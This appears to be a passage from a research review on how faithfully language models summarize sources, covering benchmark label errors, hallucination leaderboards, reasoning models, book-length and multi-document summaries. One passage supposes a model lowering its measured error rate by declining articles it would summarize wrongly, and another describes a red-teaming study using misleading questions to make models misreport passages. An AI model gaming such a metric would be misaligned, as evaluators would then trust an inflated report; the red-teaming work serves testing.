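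Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, since one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. The researchers calculated that the judges would have to misjudge 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32% on AggreFact-Other to produce it. On the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would be enough. When the researchers labelled 25 summaries per benchmark themselves, every judge's estimated error rate was too low to explain the pattern. But the samples were small, and on AggreFact-CNN every judge's confidence interval extends above 17.5%, contrary to the paper's main text.

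The two benchmarks with the most consistent results are the weakest evidence about annotators. The "faithful" summaries in HaluEval are the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, which nobody had checked. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers and isolated claims. Only texts that mix supported and unsupported sentences can distinguish the mean from the minimum. The researchers found such a mix in 4% of their AggreFact-Other sample, after discarding 54% of its sentences as unclear.

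A follow-up on two other datasets avoids some of these problems because people had labelled each sentence separately. The judges scored the claims within each sentence, and the mean of those scores worked better than the minimum in all ten comparisons. However, the researchers confirmed only 9 of the 20 suspected errors they reviewed there.

The more direct evidence comes from summaries that were labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged a sentence. One of the researchers compared a sample of these sentences with their sources.

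| Benchmark | Mostly contains | "Faithful" summaries with a flagged sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | Answers and claims | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | Summaries of long documents | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | News summaries | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors are plain mistakes. One summary put Barcelona six points clear, but in the article the manager was six games away from the title. Others are leftover boilerplate, such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which doesn't really misreport a finding. In the follow-up, one confirmed error was describing a genetic disorder as "rare". The source doesn't include that description, but it is probably true, and Bao and colleagues' annotators might well have labelled it benign. So some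 of what looks like averaging may be a more permissive view of support.

A label of "faithful" often means "mostly faithful", whether annotators average on purpose or apply the strict rule but overlook some errors. The correlations fit both explanations, because someone who overlooks some errors will also pass more summaries with one error than with four.

### Rankings of judge models

Researchers usually rank judge models by how often they agree with human labels. If a text is labeled faithful despite a single error, a judge that catches the error is scored as wrong, and a more lenient judge can rank above it. *Averaging Bias* makes this argument but doesn't re-rank any judges.

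Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 pairs of documents and claims from 14 benchmarks, each labeled for whether the document supports the claim, and had four models check the labels. They then inspected 344 pairs in which a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that passed an automatic check. Two people reviewed each pair, taking about four minutes on average, and initially agreed on only 52% of them. They finally judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the collection) and 159 pairs ambiguous (9.1%). These percentages don't carry over to the full benchmarks, because Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many vague claims and balanced the labels.

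When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous pairs, the ranking of the nine judges they compared changed. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Part of this shift may come from the review method, which used four large general-purpose models to flag questionable labels and showed the reviewers those models' reasoning before they decided. Seo and colleagues left these four models out of the ranking, but other large models probably make many of the same judgments, which would put MiniCheck at a disadvantage.

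In the portion from AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail data, the original annotators had also rejected many claims that the article did support, and the corrections raised the number of claims labelled as supported from 47 to 62. Human labels evidently contain errors in both directions, so when a judge disagrees with them, it could be too strict, too lenient or right.

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) reported that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels were wrong, based on cases where GPT-4 disagreed with them. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic judges, lists as a limitation that it assumes such labels are accurate. When two judges score within a few points of each other, their ranking may depend more on mistakes in the labels than on which judge finds errors better.

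## How often do current models misreport a source, and do stronger models do it less?

Published hallucination rates for well-known models range from under 1% to over 20%, but much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini-high (o3-mini at a high reasoning setting) had hallucination rates of 0.8% and 12.52% on two leaderboards run by a single company.

That company, Vectara, sells tools for building software that answers from a customer's documents. Its products include HHEM, a model that detects hallucinations, and a tool that corrects them, so Vectara gains when buyers worry about hallucinations. Its own language model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fourth on the April 2025 leaderboard, which used HHEM as the judge. These interests are a good reason to compare the rates with results from groups that don't sell such tools, though they don't make the rates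 wrong.

### How Vectara's leaderboard works

Vectara puts every model through the same steps:

1. The model receives an article and a fixed prompt. The prompt asks for a concise summary that uses only the article, infers nothing, keeps the article's tone and runs to no more than 20% of its length.
2. The model writes a summary, or declines with a set sentence if it cannot summarize the text.
3. HHEM compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1.
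4. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate leaves out refusals:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{summaries that score below } 0.5}{\text{articles that the model summarized}}$$

HHEM does all the scoring, and its score doesn't show how many errors a summary contains or how serious they are.

Leaving refusals out of the error rate is fair to a model that declines an unreadable text, but it also lowers the rate of a model that declines articles it would have summarized wrongly. Suppose a model would make errors in 8 of 100 summaries and declines five of those eight articles. Its error rate falls from 8% to about 3% (3 of 95), although it is no better at summarizing. Vectara therefore publishes each model's answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. The model in this example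 would still meet that threshold, though there is no sign that any model behaves this way.

In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, the model gets a document, a request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. Three judge models from different companies check whether the response meets the request and whether the document supports all of it. A response has to pass both checks, and the final score averages the three judges' scores. A vague answer that avoids risky details can therefore fail, even though it would score well under Vectara's rule.

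### The old articles and the new ones

Vectara changed its articles in November 2025 because the leading models had bunched together near zero.

| | Old set (April 2025 results) | New set (November 2025 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | About 1,000 | Over 7,700 |
| Content | Short texts, mostly CNN/DailyMail news | Ten fields, including law, medicine and finance |
| Longest article | Short | 32,000 tokens |
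| Lowest rate | 0.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) |

On the new set, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so these rates describe late 2025.

The old set was too small to rank the top models. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) bases its April 2025 rates on the 831 documents that every model had summarized. A rate of 0.8% is about seven of those summaries, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 1.7%. The rates of the top fifteen models all fall within that range. The new set gives much more precise rates, with margins of about ±0.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% and ±0.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%.

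The old documents were also public, and CNN/DailyMail had been a standard training set for years. Vectara keeps the new articles private, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to them.

About half of the new articles are what Vectara calls high complexity, and rates were consistently higher on these. Vectara gives a first-person article about panic attacks as an example of an easy text, and a passage from a computer chip's manual as an example of a hard one. The passage explains what sixteen input pins control when the device starts. For example, pins 0 to 4 set the order in which the chip tries its boot modes, and pins 8 and 9 select an Ethernet mode. A loose paraphrase of the panic article can still be faithful, but one wrong digit makes a summary of the manual unfaithful. Rates also tended to be higher for longer articles, and they varied by subject in a fairly consistent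 way across models.

The articles, the prompt and most of the leading models all changed at once, so the higher rates on the new set don't mean that models got worse during 2025. The length limit may also have raised the rates, because a summary 20% as long as a very long article has many more chances for an error than the 60 to 100 words typical of the old test.

### The same models under a second judge

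Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) covers summaries, answers to questions about a document, and text written from structured data, such as a description of a business based on its database entry. It uses a general language model as the judge instead of HHEM. Before assessing an output, the judge receives examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other models' outputs from the same source.

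These examples help because models tend to get the same details wrong. If three models have confused the number of women in the sleeping-pill trial with the minutes of sleep they gained, a judge that has seen those errors will probably check for the same mistake in a fourth summary. It might be less likely to catch an error that no earlier model made.

Eleven models appear in both FaithJudge's published results and the April 2025 table, though a few of them in slightly different versions.

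| Model | Old leaderboard | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 6.26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% | 6.65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.2% | 11.94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 11.94% |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 12.52% |
| Grok-3 | 2.1% | 15.26% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 15.85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 16.05% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 16.44% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.1% | 17.03% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3% | 20.74% |

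Every rate is higher on FaithJudge than on the old leaderboard, but the increase varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is nearly four times as high, and o3-mini-high's is more than fifteen times as high. The order of the models changes less, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 between the two columns, where 1 would mean an identical order. The old leaderboard was therefore a fair guide to which models would do well on FaithJudge, but a very poor guide to how often they would fail.

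The two tests use different sources, tasks and judges, so the table cannot show how much each difference contributes to the gap. The change of judge is unlikely to explain all of it. If 12.5% of o3-mini-high's summaries on the old set had really been unfaithful, HHEM would have had to miss about 94% of them to produce a rate of 0.8%, which seems too many even for a weak detector. Harder material probably accounts for a large part of the rise, since some of FaithJudge's sources are the deliberately difficult *FaithBench* passages.

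FaithJudge's combined rate also hides differences between its tasks. Writing from a database entry mostly requires the model to copy values correctly and not invent any for empty fields. Summarizing requires it to choose what to include and condense it, and answering a question requires it to notice when the document doesn't contain the answer. Two models with the same combined rate could therefore suit different tasks.

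Small differences in this table are no more reliable than those at the top of the old leaderboard. The FaithJudge rates are all consistent with a test of 511 items, in which case GPT-4.1 and o3-mini-high would differ by only three outputs.

### Tests from universities

HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* tests 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. It scores factual and faithful hallucination separately, then ranks the models on both. GPT-5 took the first two places, in its "Thinking" and "Auto" settings, with the Claude 4 Opus models close behind.

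HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gave both GPT-5 settings a score of 100 on faithfulness. More than one in ten of GPT-5's summaries failed on Vectara's new articles, and Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of its sentences failed. These results could all be right. The Hong Kong score is broader than a measure of support from a source, since it also counts whether a model followed its instructions, and a score of 100 means the test was too easy to find GPT-5's limits.

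In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had some models write questions designed to trip up others. The attacking model read a passage and wrote three questions about it, each of a different kind. The target model was given the same passage and answered each question, and three other models voted on whether the answer was faithful.

One question about a passage on the Normans asks how their Mediterranean origins influenced their architecture, "given that" they came from southern France, which they did not. A model that answers without correcting the false claim will misreport the passage, even though the claim came from the user. Questions that mislead the model in this and similar ways raised the rate of unfaithful answers by up to 7.9%. A plain request for a summary contains no false claim, so a model's error rate on summaries may understate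 how often it misreports a document to someone who has misremembered it.

Alotaibi and colleagues also found that models were consistently less faithful in Arabic than in English, both when answering questions and when summarizing. The jury consisted of language models, and the researchers report that subtle errors were hard to detect across languages. If those models are worse at judging Arabic text, they could miss errors or flag faithful statements as errors, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is plausible, since most models are trained on far more English than Arabic. The Hong Kong study tested models only in Chinese, so it can't be used for this comparison.

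### Do stronger models misreport less?

On the old leaderboard, successive models from most developers did improve, though not all the way to the newest.

| Developer | Older model | Later model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2: 17.4% | Claude 3 Opus: 10.1% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 4.4% |
| Google | PaLM 2: 14.1% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 9.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.1% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 5.9% | Llama 3 70B: 4.1% | Llama 4 Maverick: 4.6% |
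| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1.9% | GPT-4o: 1.5% | o3: 6.8% |

GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but their results here differ by only three or four summaries. o3 is stronger than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming, but its rate of unfaithful summaries is more than four times as high.

Increasing size helped small models much more than large ones, most clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. A model's size is roughly measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.

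| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 25.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Increasing model size beyond 7 billion parameters brought no further gain. Qwen3-0.6B, a later model small enough to run on a phone, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4.4%. Alotaibi and colleagues also concluded that a model's design seemed to matter more than its parameter count, at least within the model families they tested.

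A short news article is easy to summarize safely by staying close to its wording, and a small model can do that. The rate doesn't measure whether the summary was any good, so Qwen3-0.6B may well have written duller summaries than Claude, or chosen worse details, without getting a worse score on the leaderboard.

Results from harder tests conflict on whether stronger models misreport sources less. On FaithJudge, the models from Google and OpenAI mostly beat the smaller open ones, and in the Hong Kong test the strongest models of the time did best. On Vectara's new articles, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate was four times as high. DeepSeek-V3.2 and models from Mistral and IBM came close to the lowest rate. A stronger model is probably better at understanding a difficult source, but it may also tend more to explain, connect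 and interpret, which a strict test penalizes. This would explain the conflict, though none of these tests measured that tendency directly.

### Does reasoning make summaries less faithful?

All the models that Vectara singled out for rates above 10% on its new articles are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning may not be the cause of their unfaithful summaries, because these models also differ from the leaders in size, training and style. A fair test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, or at least two closely related models. The April 2025 table contains four such pairs.

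| Without reasoning | Rate | Words per summary | With reasoning | Rate | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 4.5% | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 |

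Claude is the only model tested both with and without reasoning, and the results differed by about one summary. The models in the other pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. The two GPT-5 settings in the Hong Kong study are nearly a direct comparison, but both scored 100, so the comparison is not very informative.

Length explains some of the remaining gaps. QwQ's summaries were three times as long as those of Qwen2.5-32B. If errors were independent and equally likely per word, a 3.0% error rate on the short summaries would become about 8.6% on the long ones, roughly halfway to the 16.1% measured with HHEM. Gemini's thinking version wrote 22% more than the non-thinking version, which under the same assumption would raise the rate from 1.3% to about 1.6%. Alotaibi and colleagues also found that limiting length reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. But length cannot explain DeepSeek-R1's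 higher rate, because its summaries were shorter than V3's and failed nearly four times as often.

Across the whole table, summary length is a weak guide to how often a model misreports its source. The fifteen models with the lowest rates averaged 73 words per summary, and the fifteen with the highest averaged 88, or 80 without QwQ.

Another possibility is that reasoning models infer more. In the sleeping-pill report, six of the 24 women on the pill felt dizzy. A reasoning model might write that a quarter of them did. This follows directly from the figures, so the summary is faithful, but Vectara now instructs models not to infer, and HHEM could score the sentence either way. A model might also write that dizziness was a side effect of the pill, which the report doesn't establish without a figure for the placebo group. Ding and colleagues' results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, since sentences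 that needed outside knowledge or had several readings were more than twice as common as plainly unfaithful ones.

Reasoning models may also paraphrase more freely, which could raise the rate in two ways. Freer wording gives the model more chances to change the meaning, and it also makes a faithful sentence harder for a detector to match with its source. The second problem can be large. Suppose two models each write unfaithful summaries 4% of the time, and HHEM catches 70% of these. For the model that stays close to the source, HHEM wrongly flags 1% of the good summaries. For the model that rewords, it wrongly flags 8%. These are invented figures, but they show what would happen:

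| | Real errors caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays close to the source | 2.8% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Rewords freely | 2.8% | 7.7% | 10.5% |

The second model looks almost three times as bad, although the two are equally faithful. HHEM's false alarms must have been rare for the leaders on the old set, because it passed more than 99% of their summaries, but its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower for models with a different style. Detectors do poorly on difficult cases. On *FaithBench*, a set built from cases on which detectors disagreed, the best one reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%, where guessing gives 50%.

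FaithJudge's results give some support to the idea that a model's measured rate depends on the detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1-0528 (a later version of DeepSeek-R1) have the three lowest rates in its published results, and all three are reasoning models. R1-0528's rate was 9.78%, lower than those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, whereas HHEM had given the original R1 a much higher rate than either. The newer version may simply be more faithful, so this is weak evidence at best.

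Training looks like a more likely cause than the reasoning step itself. When DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025, the new version still answered without a separate reasoning step, but its rate on the old leaderboard rose from 3.9% to 8.0%, even though its summaries became shorter. Rates also varied widely among OpenAI's reasoning models, at 0.8% for o3-mini-high, 2.4% for o1, 4.6% for o4-mini and 6.8% for o3. The rate for o3-mini-high was one of the lowest in the table, which would be surprising if reasoning by itself made models unfaithful.

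Some reasoning models do badly on Vectara's leaderboards, but there is little evidence that turning reasoning on makes a given model less faithful. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet result covers only one model and one set of short articles, and the effect could be different on a chip manual. A better test would run several models on the new articles with reasoning on and off, keep summary length fixed, and have people check the summaries that HHEM flags and a sample of those it passes.

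## What goes wrong when the source is very long, or when there are several?

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. In 2023, GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, while a novel often has more than 100,000, so the model could only summarize a book in pieces. Some models now accept a million tokens, but they don't necessarily summarize such long texts correctly. Even among articles of up to 32,000 tokens, Vectara found higher hallucination rates for the longer ones.

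### Summarizing a book in pieces

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two common procedures for summarizing a book. Both start by dividing the book into chunks. A 120,000-token book makes 59 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens.

- **Hierarchical merging:** The model summarizes every chunk separately. It then merges neighbouring summaries, and merges the results again, until a single summary covers the whole book.
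- **Incremental updating:** The model summarizes the first chunk, then reads the second chunk alongside that summary and writes a new version that covers both. It works through the whole book this way, shortening the running summary whenever it grows too long.

Researchers still use both for books that exceed a model's window, for example in *BookAsSumQA* (2025).

Suppose a chunk of a novel contains a letter to Anna from her sister, and the summary of that chunk calls it a letter from Anna. The model merges the chunk summaries without seeing the novel again, so it can't detect the mistake. The merged text can therefore be faithful to the summaries but not to the book. If another chunk's summary mentions the sister's letter correctly, the model might even reconcile the two by describing two letters. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*,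 warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations.

Merging also means that the model summarizes each chunk without knowing what came before. A chunk that begins in the middle of a flashback may look like the present, and "he" may refer to someone whose name appears only in the previous chunk. Updating reduces this problem because the running summary supplies some background, but material from the early chapters then goes through many more rewrites. Small risks add up over many rewrites just as they do over the many claims in a summary. If each rewrite independently has a 1% chance of distorting a given claim, the risk for a claim from the first of the 59 chunks is:

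| Procedure | Rewrites after the first summary | Chance of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, four summaries at a time | 3 | 3% |
| Updating | 58 | 44% |

The real gap is probably smaller, since an update can leave most of the running summary unchanged.

Chang and colleagues measured coherence instead of faithfulness. Their annotators read GPT-4's summaries of 100 recent books, without reading the books, and marked 840 confusing passages in the summaries made by updating and 353 in those made by merging. Some of these passages also look unfaithful. In one summary, a character marries his brother to a woman who seems to be their mother. The researchers also compared several summaries of one novel with the book and found that GPT-4 had given a character's parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. The annotators still preferred updating for its level of detail in 83% of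 comparisons.

One remedy is to show the model parts of the original text at every merge. Ou and Lapata tested this with two Llama 3.1 models on court documents and novels of more than 100,000 tokens. They selected relevant passages from each chunk and gave them to the model either alongside the summaries or in place of them. At least one version beat plain merging on nearly every automatic score. Replacing the summaries gave the largest gains on scores that compare the result with the source, about 10 points on one of them for novels. Part of the gain could come from copying, since summaries written directly from source passages may copy more and such scores tend to reward that.

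Dividing a text that fits into the context window may make the summary less faithful. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) found in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* that merging and updating both produced less faithful summaries than a single plain request to GPT-4o. With updating, the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to switch to the newest document.

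### Book summaries checked by people who had read the books

Checking a book summary properly requires someone who knows the book, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. The books were new, so the models were unlikely to have seen them or any summaries of them in training. Five models summarized each of 26 books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled every claim and gave their reasons, with quotations from the book where possible. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours.

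| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Under the strict definition, which counts partly supported claims as unfaithful, about 9% of Claude's claims and about 20% of GPT-4's are unfaithful. Only five of the summaries had no faults, which is roughly what we would expect at these rates. With 23 claims per summary and independent errors, even Claude would produce a faultless summary only about one time in nine.

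Claude's lead doesn't show how much merging harms a summary. Claude rarely had to merge anything, because most of the books fit in a single chunk, but it could also have led because it was a different model. GPT-4 Turbo received chunks about 50 times as long as GPT-4's and did no better.

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims:

| Subject of the claim | Share | Example | What the reader objected |
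|---|---|---|---|
| State of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father pressures him to join the family business. | The father bribes people so that Roman gets his dream job. |
| Event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about a stolen manuscript. | Patricia never confronts her. |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders were meticulous. | He becomes a suspect because he abused Lilly. |
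| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear. | It is largely linear. |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Juniper admires Athena. | Nothing in the book shows this. |

These errors are harder to find than the swapped names and dates in news summaries. For half of the claims, no single passage was enough to refute them, so the reader had to combine evidence or draw an inference. A relationship can also change over a novel, so a claim that is correct for chapter 5 may be wrong for the book as a whole.

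Some errors came from text outside the story, such as the dedications and author biographies in the electronic copies. Several models confused names from these pages with characters or invented whole plots around them. Claude avoided this, but it refused to merge the summaries for two books because the extra pages made them inconsistent.

Models were poor at checking these claims. The best of them, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its prompt, reached an F1 score of 0.58 on unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of unfaithful claims that the model caught with the share of its flagged claims that were in fact unfaithful, and a perfect score is 1. The test was small, covering seven of the shorter books and 69 unfaithful claims, but it is a good reason to distrust automatic scores for book summaries.

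*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports faithfulness scores from 0.151 to 0.674 for sentences in book summaries by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Sentences unrelated to any key fact of the book scored especially low. These scores suggest that books remained difficult for the models of late 2024. They are far below those in *FABLES*, but the two studies differ in their units and in who did the checking, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse.

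### Does the position of a fact matter?

Models often overlook facts in the middle of a long input, a problem researchers call "lost in the middle". Wan and colleagues tested whether models also misreport those facts more often. They divided each source into parts, usually five, and had the judge model MiniCheck score every summary sentence against each part. They matched each sentence to the part that supported it best and used that score as the sentence's faithfulness score.

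On four of six datasets, summary sentences about the first and last parts of the source were generally more faithful than those about the middle. The content could explain this, since the middle of a scientific paper contains the methods and results, which are easier to get wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore also moved the most important parts to the start, middle or end and had GPT-4o summarize the text again.

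| Dataset | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience (scientific papers) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

*Faithfulness scores for the whole summary; higher is better.*

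The middle was the worst position on two datasets and the best on two others, so the earlier dip in the middle for ArXiv and PubMed may have come from the content. On SummHay, by far the longest source at about 88,000 words, the end scored much better than the beginning. MiniCheck, which produced these scores, is also not very accurate on long summaries. When Wan and colleagues compared it with human labels, its balanced accuracy was about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The differences of one or two points in the table are too small to interpret, but the 22-point difference on SummHay is harder to dismiss.

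Wan and colleagues suggest that models focus on the end of the input once it is long enough. In *FABLES*, readers similarly found too much weight on the end of the book in at least a fifth of Claude's summaries. But according to the literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the effect also depends on the length of the input and the task. Moving the important material to one particular place therefore will not reliably fix the problem.

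### Newer models with long windows

Recent models find individual facts very reliably in texts up to a certain length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test in which five models answered questions about a text called the Book of Veyra. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled 98% to 100% of the facts, however the prompt was formatted. Two of the models, Sonnet 5 and Gemini Flash, also received longer versions, still within the million tokens that both officially accept, and the format began to matter. Sonnet 5's best and worst formats differed by 12 percentage points at 256,000 tokens and 20 points at 512,000, while Gemini Flash's differed by only 5 and 7 points.

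Summarizing requires a model to choose and connect facts as well as recall them. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The sources included extremely long documents and sets of news articles. On a five-point scale, people rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but they rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude as more coherent. When the models judged summaries other than their own, they also rated the human ones as more faithful.

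This suggests that current models still misreport difficult sources more than a careful writer does. But the ratings are averages over five datasets, only some of which test length, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from long texts. Crowdworkers rated the summaries, and *FABLES* showed that checking a summary against a very long document is slow even for someone who already knows the text.

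Reasoning may help with long documents. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 were more faithful than models that summarized directly, most clearly on long sources. In a smaller comparison of five systems, people judged GPT-5 the most faithful and the least concise. These results are further evidence that reasoning does not in itself make summaries less faithful.

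Models can summarize famous books from memory, which is another problem for tests that use them. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compares summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from memory with summaries they based on the full text. Those based on the text were usually rated higher, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, those written from memory were often rated higher. The judges were also models and may have remembered the same books. A summary of a classic can therefore look faithful even when the model has barely used the text it was given. Testing with an abridged or altered edition would reveal this.

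### What a second document adds

Several documents together can be as long as a book, and they also allow errors that are impossible with a single source. Here are two invented reports of one event:

> **Report A:** A fire broke out at a textile factory on Tuesday. The fire service said that 12 people had died.

> **Report B:** A hospital doctor said that 17 people had died in Tuesday's fire at the textile factory. A union official said that the exits had been locked. In 2019, a fire at the same company's warehouse killed four people.

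| Summary | Comparison with the reports |
|---|---|
| The fire service put the death toll at 12, and a hospital doctor put it at 17. | Faithful. |
| The fire service said that 17 people had died. | The figure belongs to the doctor. |
| A fire at the company's warehouse on Tuesday killed 17 people. | This merges Tuesday's fire with the one in 2019. |
| Both reports state that the exits had been locked. | Only Report B mentions the exits. |
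| The fire killed about 15 people. | Neither report gives this figure. |
| The death toll rose from 12 to 17. | Neither report shows which count came first. |

The last version is tempting because death tolls often rise, and it hides the disagreement. "At least 12 people died" also hides the disagreement, but it is faithful because it follows from either figure.

"The fire killed 17 people" is harder to judge, because Report B supports it and Report A contradicts it. The usual definition of faithfulness doesn't work here, because nobody can accept both reports in full, and in strict logic a contradiction entails every claim. The simplest repair is to treat the source as a set of attributed statements. It is consistent to say that the fire service gave one figure and the doctor gave another. The source then supports the first summary in the table, but not the unattributed claim that 17 people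 died.

Automatic checks can pass a summary that hides a disagreement between sources and fail one that reports it. Wan and colleagues recommend scoring each sentence against every document separately and keeping the highest score. If Report A gives 12 deaths in a fire and Report B gives 17, a sentence with either figure alone passes, because one report supports it. A faithful sentence with both figures could fail, because neither report supports all of it. The rule works well when documents cover different things, but it is a poor test of how a summary handles disagreement.

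### How often models misreport a set of documents

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (*From Single to Multi*, 2024) used two collections of 500 artificial documents each, one of news articles and one of conversations. Their creators generated every document from a list of "insights" (short pieces of information) and repeated each insight in at least six documents, so the researchers could tell which insights any group of documents contained.

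Each test went as follows:

1. A model received between 2 and 10 documents and a subtopic.
2. It wrote a list of bullet points about that subtopic.
3. GPT-4o mini compared each bullet point with the known insights on the subtopic.
4. A bullet point that matched none of them counted as hallucinated.

The five models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Their average hallucination rates ranged from about 20% to 45% of bullet points for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations. Going from 2 documents to 10 changed most models' rates by no more than 5 percentage points, although Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by up to 10. However, the models missed more of the relevant insights as the number of documents grew.

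The 75% figure greatly overstates how often the models misreported the documents. The researchers checked more than 700 bullet points against the documents and found that most of the errors were points that were off topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. In the news sample, misrepresented details made up 9% to 37% of errors, depending on the model, and fabrications made up at most 9%. If 30% of a model's bullet points counted as hallucinated and a fifth of those misreported the documents, 6% of its bullet points would be unfaithful in the usual sense.

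A second version of the test asked only for information that the documents shared, and the hallucination rate rose by about 10 points for news and 4 for conversations. Between 59% and 67% of the errors that the researchers examined in the news summaries were insights that appeared in only one of the two documents. As with the locked exits, the summaries attributed one source's claim to both. The claim may be accurate, but a reader who wanted confirmation from a second source would wrongly believe it existed.

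### Sources that disagree

The documents in that study never contradicted each other. Sources that disagree need separate tests, because a model can report each source accurately when it is given them one at a time and still obscure their differences when it combines them. The same problem arises with medical trials that reach different results.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes three problems with models that go straight from several documents to a summary: they remove repetition without indicating it, obscure disagreements, and cite only one document for a claim that several support. If a third report also gave 17 deaths, a summary that cited only Report B would understate the support for that figure. The paper proposes tracking the source of each claim throughout the process instead of adding citations after the summary is written.

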